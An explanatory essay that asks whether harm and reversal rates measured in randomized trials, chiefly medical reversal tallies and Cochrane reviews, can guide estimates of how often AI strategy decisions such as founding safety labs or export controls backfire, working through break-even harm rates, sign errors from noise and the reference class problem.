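# Do reversal rates from randomized trials apply to AI strategy decisions?

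## The question and why the answer matters

In a randomized trial, researchers assign an intervention by chance so that they can attribute a difference in outcomes to it. To learn whether a drug prevents deaths after a heart attack, they recruit patients, randomly assign each one to receive either the drug or a placebo or usual care, and count the deaths in each group. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, severity of illness and traits nobody measured. If the death rates then differ by more than chance would plausibly produce, the drug is the likely reason. Most randomized trials are medical, but researchers also run them in education, policing and development aid.

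Some randomized trials have found that a practice experts confidently expected to help does nothing or does harm. People who try to steer the development of AI are also confident about which companies to found or which technologies to restrict, but they have no trials of those choices. The question is whether the trial record is any guide to how often such choices backfire.

### The sign of an effect

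The sign of an effect is whether an intervention makes the chosen outcome better or worse than it would otherwise have been. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients die under the usual care, and another 1,000 patients get a new drug. If 70 patients on the drug die, the drug has a benefit. If 130 die, the result is a sign reversal, meaning that an intervention people expected to improve an outcome makes it worse. If 98 die, the trial has a null result, meaning that it finds no clear effect in either direction.

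A null result does not prove that the effect is zero. In groups of this size, chance alone can shift the difference by about twenty deaths, so 98 deaths against 100 could come from a drug that prevents twenty deaths per thousand patients, one that has no effect, or one that causes twenty. The harm rate of a set of interventions is the share whose effect is a sign reversal. If 10 of 100 promising drugs raise deaths, the harm rate is 10%, however many of the other 90 have no effect.

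Whether an intervention helps or harms depends on the outcome, since a drug can lower blood pressure but increase deaths. The answer also depends on what would have happened without the intervention. Patients may recover while taking a harmful drug, but more slowly than they would have without it. A trial's control group provides this comparison, but outside trials someone has to imagine it.

### Decisions without a control group

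An AI strategy decision, as the term is used here, is a choice that someone makes to improve the long-run outcome of AI development, once and without a comparison group. Four examples recur in the debate:

- Founding a safety-focused laboratory, in the hope that it will work out safety measures cheap enough for competitors to copy.
- Research on training models from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to make it behave as they want.
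- Chip export controls, by which a government tries to slow a rival country's AI development.
- Testing models for dangerous capabilities, so that developers learn of a danger in time to take precautions.

Holden Karnofsky, who works at the AI company Anthropic, explained the hope in the laboratory case in a 2025 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. All four decisions could also do more harm than good. *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* mentions the worry that human-feedback research and capability tests speed up AI progress, and adds that AI safety activity contributed, to varying extents, to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. It also warns that many attempts to govern AI could raise the risk of conflict between great powers.

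Someone who makes an AI strategy decision may never find out whether it helped or did harm, whereas a company that sells a bad product finds out by losing money. *Why Even Experts Don't Know What to Do About AI Risk* (2026), which Luc Brinkman co-wrote, uses the term "hidden failure" for projects that fail to have a positive impact without the people in them realising it. A project can have users, citations and funding and still make things worse, because these measure how much people have taken it up rather than whether it reduces the risk.

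In *AI safety seems hard to measure*, Karnofsky contrasts AI safety research with car safety, where engineers can test a design, change it if the test goes badly, and test again. He wishes AI safety research worked this way and argues that apparent success in it can mislead. The problem is worse for the most powerful systems. As *All technical alignment plans are steps in the dark* points out, an AI that could take over the world and wanted to would leave nobody a second attempt. Narrower questions about AI do allow experiments. For example, METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026) draws on a randomized trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory biology. But nobody can run such a trial on a strategy decision like founding an AI lab, because it would require many otherwise identical worlds.

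### The borrowed-rate argument

A borrowed rate is a harm rate measured in one set of cases and applied to decisions outside it. The argument for borrowing one from trials has three premises.

1. Randomized trials often contradict confident expectations: a measurable share of the interventions that informed people expected to help turn out to do harm.
2. AI strategists have no trials of their decisions, and they are otherwise no worse placed to foresee the effects than the people whose expectations the trials checked.
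3. The tested interventions and the AI decisions belong to one reference class, so that a frequency in the tested part is evidence about the untested part.
4. Therefore AI strategists should discount their expectations by at least the same rate.

A reference class is the set of past cases whose frequencies one uses to judge a new case. An insurer pricing a policy for a young driver looks up how often young drivers crash. The choice of class can change the answer, since the same person also drives a small car and lives in a quiet town, and each group has its own accident rate. The founding of an AI laboratory might belong with new medical treatments, technology companies, or past entries into arms races. Premise 3 often goes unstated, but without it the first two premises give no number for AI.

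Critics can challenge the conclusion in three ways. Those who expect a lower rate for AI can reject premise 1 as a description of *confident* expectations. Researchers have most reason to run a trial when they are in doubt, and if they mainly test doubtful ideas, the count will overstate how often confident ones fail. Those who expect a higher rate can reject the second half of premise 2, because AI strategists not only lack trials but also wait longer for outcomes and face rivals who react to what they do. On that view "at least" is still correct, but the true rate may be far higher than the one borrowed from trials. Others can reject premise 3 and argue that nobody can estimate a rate for AI at all. If the failure rate of heart drugs is not evidence about the failure rate of export bans, counting trials more carefully will not help.

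### What the number changes

A harm rate matters to a decision through a short calculation. Let acting have probability *p* of a benefit of size *G* and probability *h* of a harm of size *L*, both in comparison with not acting, and let the remaining probability go to outcomes that make no difference. The expected gain from acting is *pG* − *hL*, so acting beats not acting when

*pG* > *hL*.

Suppose a decision has a 50% chance of benefit, a 40% chance of no effect and a 10% chance of harm, and the harm would be as large as the benefit (*G* = *L*). The expected gain is 0.5*G* − 0.1*G* = 0.4*G*. If someone reads in a summary of trials that half of all promising interventions "fail" and counts the whole 50% as harm, the expected gain becomes 0.5*G* − 0.5*G* = 0, and a worthwhile action looks no better than doing nothing. A null outcome wastes the resources spent on the action, which we can subtract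 from the expected gain, but it does not add a loss of *L*. Anyone who borrows a rate from trials therefore needs to know whether it counts only harms or also null outcomes.

Leaving the nulls aside, every outcome is either a benefit or a harm, and *p* = 1 − *h*. Acting then pays as long as (1 − *h*)*G* > *hL*, which rearranges to

*h* < *G*/(*G* + *L*).

The right-hand side is the break-even harm rate. It is 50% when harm and benefit are equally large, 25% when the harm is three times the benefit, and about 9% when it is ten times the benefit. The share of harms among outcomes that made a difference is *h*. In the example above, *h* is 10 out of 60, or about 17%, so the action is still worth taking if the harm is three times the benefit and breaks even if it is five times. For a harm rate among *all* decisions, the threshold is *G*/(*G* + *L*) multiplied by the share of decisions that make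 a difference. With 40% nulls and a threefold harm, it falls from 25% to 15%.

A harm rate alone therefore can't determine whether to act. A 10% rate is reassuring if mistakes do no more harm than successes do good, but alarming if a mistake could be irreparable. For many AI decisions, people disagree about the ratio of *L* to *G* at least as much as about *h*. A high harm rate also doesn't justify inaction by default. *G* and *L* are measured relative to not acting, so anyone who doesn't act forgoes *G* with probability *p*, and no trial has tested that choice either.

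People in the field have given rough odds that their work does more good than harm. In the 2025 interview, in a passage quoted in Brinkman's post, Karnofsky said of the odds that his work does good: "I tend to think it's worse than 51/49." He thought 60/40 more reasonable for work of smaller scope. The post paraphrases him as giving a 49% chance that his actions make things worse, which is more exact than what he said. He expected the odds to move towards "50+ε%", just above even, as people learn of more considerations, and he based his estimate on judgment rather than a count of cases. *A brief list* gives a rough 60% chance that AI safety work has been net positive so far, but its author holds that estimate very tentatively.

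With equal stakes, the formula gives an expected gain of 0.02*G* at odds of 51/49 and 0.2*G*, ten times as much, at 60/40. At 51/49, a harm only about 4% larger than the benefit cancels the gain. The action with 51/49 odds has the higher expected value only if its stakes are more than ten times larger, which people who work on AI risk often believe they are. Karnofsky says that uncertainty about whether the impact will be good or bad partially offsets the size of the impact that draws people to the work. If trial data justified moving the odds by even five percentage points, that would be enough to reverse a decision at 51/49 but would make little difference to one at 90/10.

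### Crucial considerations

A trial can show that an effect has the wrong sign even if nobody knows why. An argument can show this too. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "crucial consideration" for such an argument in *Technological revolutions* (2007), a chapter on the ethics of technologies whose long-term impact nobody can predict. He wrote that our most careful efforts to change the world "might well be pushing things further away from where they ought to be". He then imagined that we would soon discover a consideration we had ignored, and that it would convince us our struggles so far had been beside the point or worse. The passage appears in *Crucial consideration*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement.

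Bostrom (2014) defined the idea more fully in *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, a talk at Oxford. A crucial consideration is one that would overturn our conclusions about where to direct our efforts if we took it into account. It radically changes the expected value of pursuing some high-level subgoal, such as faster progress in a technology. His example is a hiker with a map and compass who fine-tunes her direction and works out how much water she can pour away to lighten her load. She then notices that the magnet in her compass has come loose, which removes the basis for her earlier reasoning.

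Such considerations can come in a series that favours first one side and then the other, which Bostrom calls a deliberation ladder. His main example is whether to fund nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at very small scales. It promises advances in medicine and clean energy, so we should fund it. But it could also yield new weapons of mass destruction, so we should not. Someone will develop it anyway, however, and it would be better if responsible people did. But responsible people are already ahead, and more money would only shorten the time to prepare. On the other hand, serious preparation may begin only once a serious project exists, and a project that starts early takes longer to finish, so we should start now. But superintelligent AI could remove the dangers of nanotechnology, while nanotechnology could not remove those of AI, so it would be better if AI came first, and we should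 oppose the funding. Open opposition, however, would antagonise the scientists whose cooperation we need. Bostrom sees no reason to think the ladder ends there, and he notes that the same pattern could apply to other technologies with large benefits and risks.

In this talk, he uses "sign" to mean whether we want more or less of something. He guessed that slower progress in computer hardware would be better, and said the sign of economic growth was very difficult to tell. He added that even a secretary who sets up a useful mailing list for a computer science department might make the world worse in expectation by speeding up AI. "Sign" means something different for trials, which measure what an intervention did. A crucial consideration changes what we should expect an intervention to do, and a decision that was sound in expectation can still end in harm.

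A simple model shows how a ladder could produce odds like Karnofsky's. Suppose that each further consideration has a 30% chance of reversing the current verdict, independently of the others. The chance that today's verdict matches the later one is then 70% after one more consideration, 58% after two (since two reversals cancel out), and about 51% after four. This decline depends on the assumption that later considerations reverse the verdict as often as early ones. If people tend to find the weightiest arguments first, the chance of a match can level off well above 50%.

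Bostrom's explanation of why ladders trouble some questions more than others bears on premise 2. Billions of people have tried to live a healthy and successful life and have received a great deal of feedback, so the basics are known, whereas someone who aims at the best outcome for the far future cares mostly about things nobody has experienced. His remedies include avoiding hasty and irrevocable action and investing in finding the missing considerations. He also suggests that anyone struck by a radical new argument should change their estimate of an action's value by less than the argument seems to warrant, since new crucial considerations keep turning up. This is already a discount based on a record of past reversals. Bostrom puts no figure on it, but researchers have been able to count reversals in randomized trials.

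## How often randomized trials find harm where benefit was expected

Doctors once widely prescribed antiarrhythmic drugs, which suppress irregular heartbeats, to heart attack survivors because they believed the drugs would prevent deaths. A placebo-controlled trial then found that the drugs increased deaths. Howick, Koletsi and colleagues (2022) describe this case in *Most healthcare interventions tested in Cochrane Reviews are not effective* and add that critics have questioned whether such famous examples are representative. Answering that requires counting how often trials find harm where benefit was expected, which several teams have done.

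Most of these teams counted medical reversals, which are established practices that turn out to be no better than an earlier or lesser standard of care. Such a practice may do harm, do nothing, or help by less than the trial could detect. A medical reversal is also a sign reversal only if the practice makes the outcome worse. None of the large medical tallies includes a separate count of sign reversals, so anyone who wants a harm rate has to work it out from the other figures.

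### Tests of established practice

The largest count comes from Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019), in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*. In 7,036 articles from *JAMA* and *The Lancet* (2003 to 2017) and the *New England Journal of Medicine* (2011 to 2017), they found 3,017 reports of randomized trials of a medical practice. Of these, 1,373 tested new practices, which doctors used only inside trials, and 1,644 tested practices already in use. In 415 of the 1,644, the results were unfavorable to the practice. The team dropped 19 of these because a systematic review, which pools the trials on a question, contradicted the trial. That left 396 medical reversals.

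These 396 reversals are 13% of all the trials, the share the paper reports, but 24% of the trials that tested established practice. The 24% is more useful here because only an established practice can be reversed.

A trial counted against a practice if it missed its primary outcome, the main test its designers had chosen in advance, or if the practice did no better than the control on a hard outcome such as death or quality of life. When a trial compared two established treatments, the more expensive one had to show a benefit. A costly treatment that works as well as a cheaper one therefore counts as a reversal, even though it leaves no patient worse off.

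Some of the cases show how much the label covers:

- **Breast screening from age 40.** A trial of 160,921 women compared yearly mammograms with usual care. After almost eleven years, the risk of dying of breast cancer was 17% lower in the screened group, but the uncertainty ran from a 34% reduction to a 4% increase. The authors count this as a reversal, although the best estimate is a benefit.
- **Vitamin A for newborns in Ghana.** Mortality was 24.5 per thousand with the supplement and 21.8 with a placebo. The estimate points towards harm, but a difference of this size could easily be chance.
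- **Compression stockings after a stroke.** Blood clots in the deep veins were about as common with the stockings (10%) as without them (10.5%). Adverse events rose from 1% to 5%, so the stockings failed at their purpose and did harm in another way.
- **Wearable trackers for weight loss.** People in a weight-loss programme lost 3.5 kg over two years with a tracker and 5.9 kg without one. This is a sign reversal, and chance is an unlikely explanation. Both groups lost weight, so without a control group the trackers would have looked like a success.
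- **Steroid implants for eye inflammation.** After seven years, patients with the implants saw worse than patients who took drugs that act on the whole body. The implants were worse than another treatment, which does not make them worse than no treatment.

Of the first ten cases that Herrera-Perez and colleagues describe in detail, only the trackers and the implants had a significantly worse main outcome. The other eight showed either no significant difference or a mix of benefit and harm. They chose the examples to cover many kinds of practice, so two in ten is only a rough estimate for the full list, but it suggests that most medical reversals are not sign reversals.

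Later evidence mostly supports the reversals. Among the systematic reviews that reached a clear conclusion, 209 confirmed the reversal and 19 refuted it. This agreement is weaker than it looks, because a review could confirm a reversal only if it included the trial that prompted it. The team found either an inconclusive review or no review for another 187 reversals.

*A decade of reversal* (Prasad, Vandross and colleagues, 2013), an earlier count, gave a higher figure. It reviewed articles published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* from 2001 to 2010. Of the 363 that tested an established practice, 146 (40%) reversed it, 138 (38%) reaffirmed it, and 79 were inconclusive. John Ioannidis, a Stanford researcher who studies the reliability of medical evidence, discussed a smaller count in an interview with Ipaktchian (2012). A little less than half of the 35 trials in that count, all published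 in 2009, found that an established practice lacked its stated benefit. Those trials probably overlap with the ten-year count, so they add little independent support.

The difference between 24% and 40% is large for studies that used similar methods and have two authors in common. The check against systematic reviews explains little of it, since the later study's figure was already 25% before that check. The definition of "established" is a more likely reason. Prasad and colleagues put 27% of the articles on medical practices in that group, whereas the later study put 54% of its trials there. Its authors concede that their definition may be broad, as they accepted practices in occasional use if they could document that use outside a trial.

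That matters for the borrowed-rate argument, which is about confident expectations. A practice in a national guideline reflects more confidence than one that a few hospitals have tried. But doctors can widely adopt a practice on thin evidence, and Ioannidis thought they had done so long ago with many of the failed practices.

### Side effects in Cochrane reviews

The organisation Cochrane publishes systematic reviews of medical treatments. Howick and colleagues randomly sampled 2,428 of its reviews from 2008 to 2021 and found 1,567 interventions that met their criteria. The reviews compared each intervention with a placebo, no treatment or usual care, which is closer to a choice between acting and doing nothing than a comparison of two active treatments would be.

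Only 87 of the interventions (5.6%) had high-quality evidence of a statistically significant benefit on the main outcome and a favourable verdict from the reviewers. Most of the others lacked high-quality evidence, but an intervention can work well before anyone has proved it to that standard, so these figures do not mean that 94% failed. For 30% of the interventions, the best available evidence was of moderate quality.

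The study also counted harms, which the reviews quantified for 577 interventions. The harm was statistically significant for 127 of these, which is 22% of the interventions with a measured harm and 8% of all the interventions. Using 8% as the overall rate assumes that every unmeasured intervention was harmless. The 22% would apply to the whole sample only if the interventions with measured harms were typical of it, but reviewers measured harms for 53% of the drugs and only 11% of the behavioural and psychological treatments. Drugs accounted for 107 of the 127 significant harms.

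Neither percentage is a rate of sign reversal, because the study recorded harms separately from the outcome that the treatment was supposed to improve. A painkiller that relieves pain and upsets the stomach would count as both beneficial and harmful. Increased mortality is the harm that would most clearly outweigh a benefit. Howick and colleagues list 40 interventions with mortality as the recorded harm, and two of them (5%) significantly increased it. If none of the 40 affected mortality, chance would still produce about one such result.

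*Cochrane systematic reviews as a source of information for practice and trials* tallies the reviewers' own conclusions in 852 Cochrane reviews from a single year. The reviewers judged at least one intervention effective in 48.5% of the reviews, and in 16.3% they concluded that doctors should not use an intervention or said they could not recommend it themselves. The 16.3% doesn't separate useless interventions from harmful ones, and a review of several interventions can count toward both percentages.

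*How doctors are betraying the Hippocratic oath*, by Harris and Buchbinder, cites estimates that around 30% of medical care as a whole is ineffective and another 10% is harmful. These estimates concern the care patients receive, so common treatments count for more than rare ones, whereas a tally of trials counts each tested practice equally. The 10% may be a fair estimate of how much care is harmful, but it doesn't measure how often a confident expectation proves wrong.

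### New treatments against established ones

The highest figure in medicine comes from trials of new treatments. *New treatments compared to established treatments in randomized trials* (Djulbegovic, Kumar and colleagues, 2012) covers 743 publicly funded trials with 297,744 patients. Most of the trials tested cancer treatments. Journals are less likely to publish disappointing results, so the team used only complete series of trials, which they could follow from registration even if the results were never published.

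Slightly more than half of the new treatments did better than the established ones, and slightly less than half did worse. On average the new treatments were a little better, with a pooled ratio of bad outcomes on the new treatment to bad outcomes on the old one of 0.91, where 1 would mean no difference. The success rate had not changed in about fifty years, despite what researchers had learned about disease in that time.

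The authors attribute the near-even split to the ethics of trials. Researchers may randomize patients only if they are uncertain which treatment is better, and most patients and doctors would refuse to take part if researchers could be 80% sure of the answer. Investigators hope their new treatment will win, which may be why new treatments win slightly more often than they lose. The near-even split therefore arises partly because trials are run only when the outcome is uncertain, which shows how selection into trials can bias these counts.

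"Slightly less than half" is also not a harm rate, because new treatments were usually compared with ones that already worked. If an established drug saves 20 lives per thousand and a new one saves 15, the new drug counts as worse, although it would clearly benefit patients who would otherwise get nothing. The review also sorted results by direction alone, so it had no category for treatments that made no detectable difference.

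Results look more favorable in published trials. In the ten-year count by Prasad and colleagues, the new practice was better than the standard of care in 756 of the 981 articles on new practices (77%). Selective publication probably explains part of the difference, and commercial funding may explain some of the rest. Djulbegovic and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of published trials in which new treatments did better in 56% of trials with public or non-profit funding and 74% of those with commercial funding.

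### Education, criminal justice and online products

Trial records outside medicine often contain even less information about harm. The Coalition for Evidence-Based Policy, an American non-profit, sorted education trials into those with positive effects and those with weak or no positive effects, so a programme that lowered test scores would fall into the same group as one that changed nothing. In criminal justice, the legal scholar Megan Stevenson argued in 2023 that most interventions tested in randomized trials have little or no lasting effect, but that claim does not address how often they cause harm.

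Online experiments separate the two more clearly. A company shows two versions of a page to randomly chosen visitors and compares the same measure, such as sales, in both groups. Ron Kohavi and colleagues, who ran such experiments at Microsoft, reported that most ideas failed to improve the measure they were meant to improve, and many made it worse. But a product team can test a doubtful idea cheaply and withdraw it within days, so it needs less confidence beforehand than a hospital does.

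### One record, several rates

The table sets out the medical tallies.

| Tally | What the studies tested | Against what | Benefit | Null | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herrera-Perez and colleagues | Established practices (1,644 trials) | An earlier or lesser standard of care | 75%, including inconclusive results | 24% together with harm | Not separated from null |
| Prasad and colleagues | Established practices (363 articles) | A lesser therapy | 38% (another 22% inconclusive) | 40% together with harm | Not separated from null |
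| Howick and colleagues | Interventions in Cochrane reviews (1,567) | Placebo, no treatment or usual care | 5.6% on high-quality evidence | No count | 8% with a significant side effect; 22% where reviews measured harms |
| *Cochrane systematic reviews as a source of information for practice and trials* | Interventions in 852 Cochrane reviews | Varies | 48.5% of reviews | 58% of reviews found insufficient evidence | 16.3% of reviews advised against or could not recommend an intervention; includes nulls |
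| Djulbegovic and colleagues | New treatments (743 trials) | Mostly established treatments | Slightly more than half | No category | Slightly less than half |

Much of the spread in these figures comes from the choice of denominator. The 146 reversals in the ten-year count are 11% of the 1,344 articles on any medical practice, 40% of the 363 articles on established practices, and 51% of the 284 articles that either reversed or reaffirmed one. All three percentages are correct, so someone can make trials look reassuring by quoting the 11% or alarming by quoting the 51%.

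The 11% and the 13% from the larger study both depend on how many trials of new practices the journals published, so their similarity does not necessarily confirm either figure. If a journal published twice as many trials of new drugs, its reversal rate would fall even if established practices were just as likely to be reversed when tested. The 51% excludes inconclusive results, so it measures how often a clear result is unfavourable. The right figures for the chance that a test of an established practice goes against it are 24% and 40%.

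The 40% and 24% figures both still include null results. If one in five reversals is a sign reversal, as in the ten cases above, the corresponding harm rates are 8% and about 5%. Only the harm rate belongs in the calculation from the first section, not the 40% "failure rate" that the same trials can support.

### Sign errors from noise

A trial can also report harm from a treatment that helps. Chance may put more of the sickest patients in the treatment group, and in a small trial a few extra deaths are enough to change the sign of the result. The risk depends on the size of the true effect compared with the standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves the estimate. If the treatment truly improves the outcome by *θ* and the standard error is *s*, the estimate has the wrong sign with probability

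Φ(−*θ*/*s*),

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable, the usual bell curve centred on zero, falls below *x*.

Suppose a drug reduces deaths from 100 to 90 per thousand patients. With 1,000 patients in each group, the standard error of the difference is about 13 deaths per thousand, so *θ*/*s* is about 0.76 and the trial has a 22% chance of showing more deaths on the drug. The next table gives the same calculation for smaller and larger trials. It also shows how often the result is statistically significant at the 5% level, and how many of the significant results have the wrong sign.

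| Patients per group | Chance of the wrong sign | Chance of a significant result | Share of significant results with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40% | 6% | 24% |
| 1,000 | 22% | 12% | 3% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 67% | Almost none |

The statisticians Andrew Gelman and John Carlin call a significant result with the wrong sign a Type S (sign) error. In the smallest trial, almost a quarter of the significant results are Type S errors. The significant results also exaggerate the effect, because a difference must exceed about 80 deaths per thousand to reach significance, eight times the drug's true effect. Small trials are common. Erik van Zwet and colleagues studied trials in the Cochrane database and estimated that most have much less power to detect the real effects of treatments than their designers planned.

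Noise can make the measured rate of harm too high or too low, depending on how harms are counted. Suppose that 90 of 100 treatments prevent ten deaths per thousand patients and the other 10 cause ten deaths per thousand. Each is tested in one trial with 1,000 patients per group. About 28 trials will show more deaths in the treated group, but about 20 of those will be of treatments that prevent deaths. Counting all 28 as harmful gives almost three times the true rate of 10%. Only one or two trials will find a statistically significant harm, so counting only those gives less than a fifth of the true rate.

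Chance could explain part of the near-even split in the trials of new treatments. Suppose every new treatment had been slightly better than the old one, with the average ratio of 0.91. If each trial had recorded 100 deaths or other bad outcomes, about 32% of the trials would still have favoured the old treatment by chance. With 400 bad outcomes per trial, the share would fall to 17%. The real treatments surely varied, and some were truly worse than the old ones, but probably fewer than the "slightly less than half" that did worse in the trials.

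A tally of medical reversals is less likely to include false harms, because it doesn't rely on the direction of the estimate. But a small trial can miss a real benefit, producing a reversal that reflects only a lack of evidence. This may have happened in the breast-screening trial, even with 160,921 women, because few women die of breast cancer in their forties.

### The range a borrower could defend

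An estimate of how often trials find harm where people confidently expected benefit should start with established practices, because their use outside trials shows that somebody expected them to work. Reversals made up 24% of the tests in the larger study and 40% in the earlier one. If the published verdicts are right, the harm rate in each study can be no higher than its reversal rate, and the two are equal only if every reversed practice was harmful.

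The share of reversals that involve harm is the least certain figure in this estimate. Two out of ten cases is statistically compatible with a true share anywhere from 3% to 56%, even before allowing for the fact that the authors picked the cases. A cautious assumption could be that between a fifth and a half of reversals involve harm. Applying the lower share to a reversal rate of 24% and the higher share to a rate of 40% gives a defensible harm rate of about 5% to 20% for established medical practices that have been tested. The 10% estimate for medical care falls inside this range, though it measures something else.

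A rate close to 50% is defensible only for the narrower question of whether a new proposal will do better than a good existing one. That rate could apply to a choice between two serious plans, but not to a choice between a plan and doing nothing.

The break-even formula uses harms as a share of the outcomes that made a difference. In the ten-year count, 138 practices proved better than a lesser therapy. If a fifth of the 146 reversals were harmful, there were about 29 harms, or 17% of the practices that made a difference, and acting is worthwhile unless the typical harm is more than about 4.7 times as large as the typical benefit. If half were harmful, there were 73 harms, or 35%, and the limit falls to 1.9 times. A harm rate from medicine would thus leave most actions worthwhile when the possible harm and benefit are equal in size, but it would count against an action whose possible harm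 is five times its possible benefit.

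## Whether a rate can be carried from tested to untested decisions

The medical trials support a harm rate of about 5% to 20% for established practices that researchers have tested. That range may not apply to AI strategy decisions, for two reasons. First, many practices never go through a trial, and these may do harm more or less often than the tested ones. Second, AI strategy and medicine may differ in how often confident people are wrong about whether an action helps or harms.

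### The reference class problem

Suppose a hospital wants to know how likely a drug for premature babies is to do harm. Past trials found that 5% of drugs and 15% of treatments for premature babies did harm (invented figures). The drug belongs to both classes. Averaging the two figures wouldn't give the answer, because drugs for premature babies could do harm more often than either class as a whole, or less often. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Every case belongs to many classes with different frequencies, and the frequencies alone don't determine which class to use.

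Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher who defined probability as a long-run frequency, proposed using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. Under this rule, if the hospital could find fifty trials of drugs for premature babies, it should use those and ignore the two broader figures. But narrower classes contain fewer cases, and the narrowest contains only the drug itself, so its frequency is either 0% or 100%. And when two classes overlap and nobody has data on the overlap, as in the hospital's case, the rule doesn't determine which class to use.

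An insurer can partly avoid the problem by trial and error. It makes thousands of similar predictions, so it can check which classes predict claims well and stop using the rest. Someone who makes a single decision and never learns how it turned out cannot check this way.

Reichenbach's rule does not support applying a rate from trials to chip export controls. Export controls form a very narrow class, with few members and no agreed outcomes, so someone following the rule has to keep widening the class to find statistics. The class eventually becomes "interventions that informed people expected to help", which includes both export controls and heart drugs. Trials supply a rate only for the *tested* interventions in that class, and export controls are not among them.

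The problem also affects people who think of a probability as a degree of belief. In *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), the philosopher Alan Hájek argued that versions of the main alternatives to the frequency view have their own reference class problems. He granted that some versions avoid the problem, but objected that they don't make clear why probabilities should guide anyone's decisions. Someone who simply feels that an AI decision has a 10% chance of doing harm needs no reference class, but can't give anyone else a reason to accept the 10%. *Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case* (2023) similarly argues that, in medical predictions, calling a patient's probability a degree of belief leaves open which facts should determine it.

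### Using outside cases anyway

There is still a strong case for looking at other people's results. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) argued that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect statistics from past cases. They base their forecasts on their own plans and scenarios, so the forecasts are too optimistic. Kahneman and Lovallo call this the inside view. The alternative, the outside view, starts from how similar cases turned out.

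Daniel Kahneman illustrates the outside view with a team he led to write a school textbook on judgment and decision making. The team expected to finish in about two years. Kahneman then asked a colleague, the curriculum expert Seymour Fox, how similar teams had done. Fox recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years, although his own forecast a few minutes earlier had been as hopeful as everyone else's. The book took eight more years. In an excerpt in the McKinsey Quarterly, Kahneman calls the accuracy of that outside forecast a fluke. He claims more modestly that the outside view will show roughly where the answer lies if people choose the reference class properly.

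Large construction projects meet that condition fairly well. Railways, for example, resemble one another, and each has a forecast cost to compare with the final one. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies such projects, built a database that planners can use to correct their cost estimates. Collins notes in *The outside view* that they have used it for Edinburgh's tram and London's Crossrail line. Nobody can compile a similar list of AI laboratories that shows how much each one changed the risk from AI.

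Where the choice of reference class is less obvious, people can pick the one that suits them. Using the medical tallies alone, a supporter of a new AI laboratory could cite a harm rate of 5%, an opponent could cite the near-even split among new treatments, and both could claim to be taking the outside view. In debates about AI, people have also stretched that term to cover extrapolating a trend, deferring to experts and dismissing an idea because it sounds strange. The studies that showed the value of reference classes don't support all of these practices.

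One way to tell a reference class from a loose analogy is to check whether the new case differs from the old ones more than they differ from each other. Export controls differ from a heart drug far more than a heart drug differs from compression stockings. If the class also includes trials of school programmes, policing and web pages, its members already vary widely, and AI decisions seem less unusual by comparison. But harm rates probably vary widely across such a class too, which makes a single average a less reliable guide to the rate for any new member.

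Without outside cases, the planners' optimism would go uncorrected. Using several reference classes and reporting how much their rates differ leaves less room to pick a convenient one. But all the rates might still come from tested interventions, which are not a random sample.

### How interventions come to be tested

Selection into trials, meaning which interventions get tested at all, can make the measured harm rate too high because researchers are more likely to test doubtful practices. In the interview *Eva Vivalt’s research suggests social science findings don’t generalize* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), the economist Eva Vivalt proposed that researchers collect forecasts of a programme's effects and use them to find where people are uncertain enough to need a trial. That would be a sensible way to spend a research budget, but it would further raise the share of doubtful practices in the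 tallies.

To see how large the distortion can be, suppose doctors use 1,000 practices. They doubt 200, of which 20% do harm, and trust the other 800, of which 5% do harm. Researchers test half of the doubted practices and a tenth of the trusted ones.

| | Practices | Harmful | Tested | Harmful among the tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubted | 200 | 40 (20%) | 100 | 20 |
| Trusted | 800 | 40 (5%) | 80 | 4 |
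| All | 1,000 | 80 (8%) | 180 | 24 (13%) |

The harm rate in the trials is 13%. Among the 820 untested practices, 56 do harm, or 7%. Using the trial rate for these practices would give almost double the true figure, even if every trial was flawless.

Screening can lower the harm rate seen in trials. Before a new drug reaches a large trial, researchers usually test it on animals and small groups of people, and an ethics board reviews the plan. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 proposals would do harm, and that screening stops 120 of these and 80 of the others. The remaining 800 proposals include 80 harmful ones, so the trials show a harm rate of 10%. The rate before screening was 20%, which would be the better guide for decisions that nobody screens.

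Ethics boards also keep some harmful actions out of trials. Vivalt was helping to run a basic income trial motivated partly by concern about job losses from technology. She pointed out that a real test of job loss would require firing people at random, and Wiblin replied that no ethics board would approve it. A tally of trials will therefore never include firing people, even though employers do it all the time.

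Researchers also tend to run trials on outcomes they can measure within a few years. People are more likely to notice and abandon a harmful practice when its results are quick and visible, so practices of this kind that last long enough to be tested may be safer than average. A trial can also miss harms that come later or fall on people outside it. The basic income trial was designed to give money to about 1,000 scattered individuals for three or five years. It could show whether they worked less, but not what would happen to wages if a whole country received the money. Many AI strategy decisions are meant to affect a whole industry or country. Wiblin and Harris mention critics who say interest in trials distracts from national economic reforms, which nobody can test this way.

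Even when researchers can test an intervention, the version in the trial may differ from the one people later adopt. Vivalt found that small projects run by charities often looked promising but performed considerably worse when governments expanded them. In Kenya, for example, Tessa Bold and colleagues found that extra teachers on short contracts raised test scores when a charity ran the programme and had no effect when the government did.

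Selective publication distorts the record outside medicine too. Collins's *Generalisability* describes a comparison by DellaVigna and Linos of trials of "nudges", small changes to how an agency presents a choice. Nudges raised take-up by 8.7 percentage points in trials published in academic journals, but by 1.4 points in 126 trials from two American units that run nudges for government. Selective publication, made worse by small samples, explained about 70% of the gap. The average effect was positive in both sets, but a change of setting can more easily reverse a smaller average effect.

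An AI strategy decision is like the trusted practices because the people who make it believe in it, but it is also like the unscreened proposals because it has had no pilot or ethics review. Selection into trials could therefore make a reversal rate borrowed from them too high or too low for AI strategy decisions.

### Bounds on the untested rate

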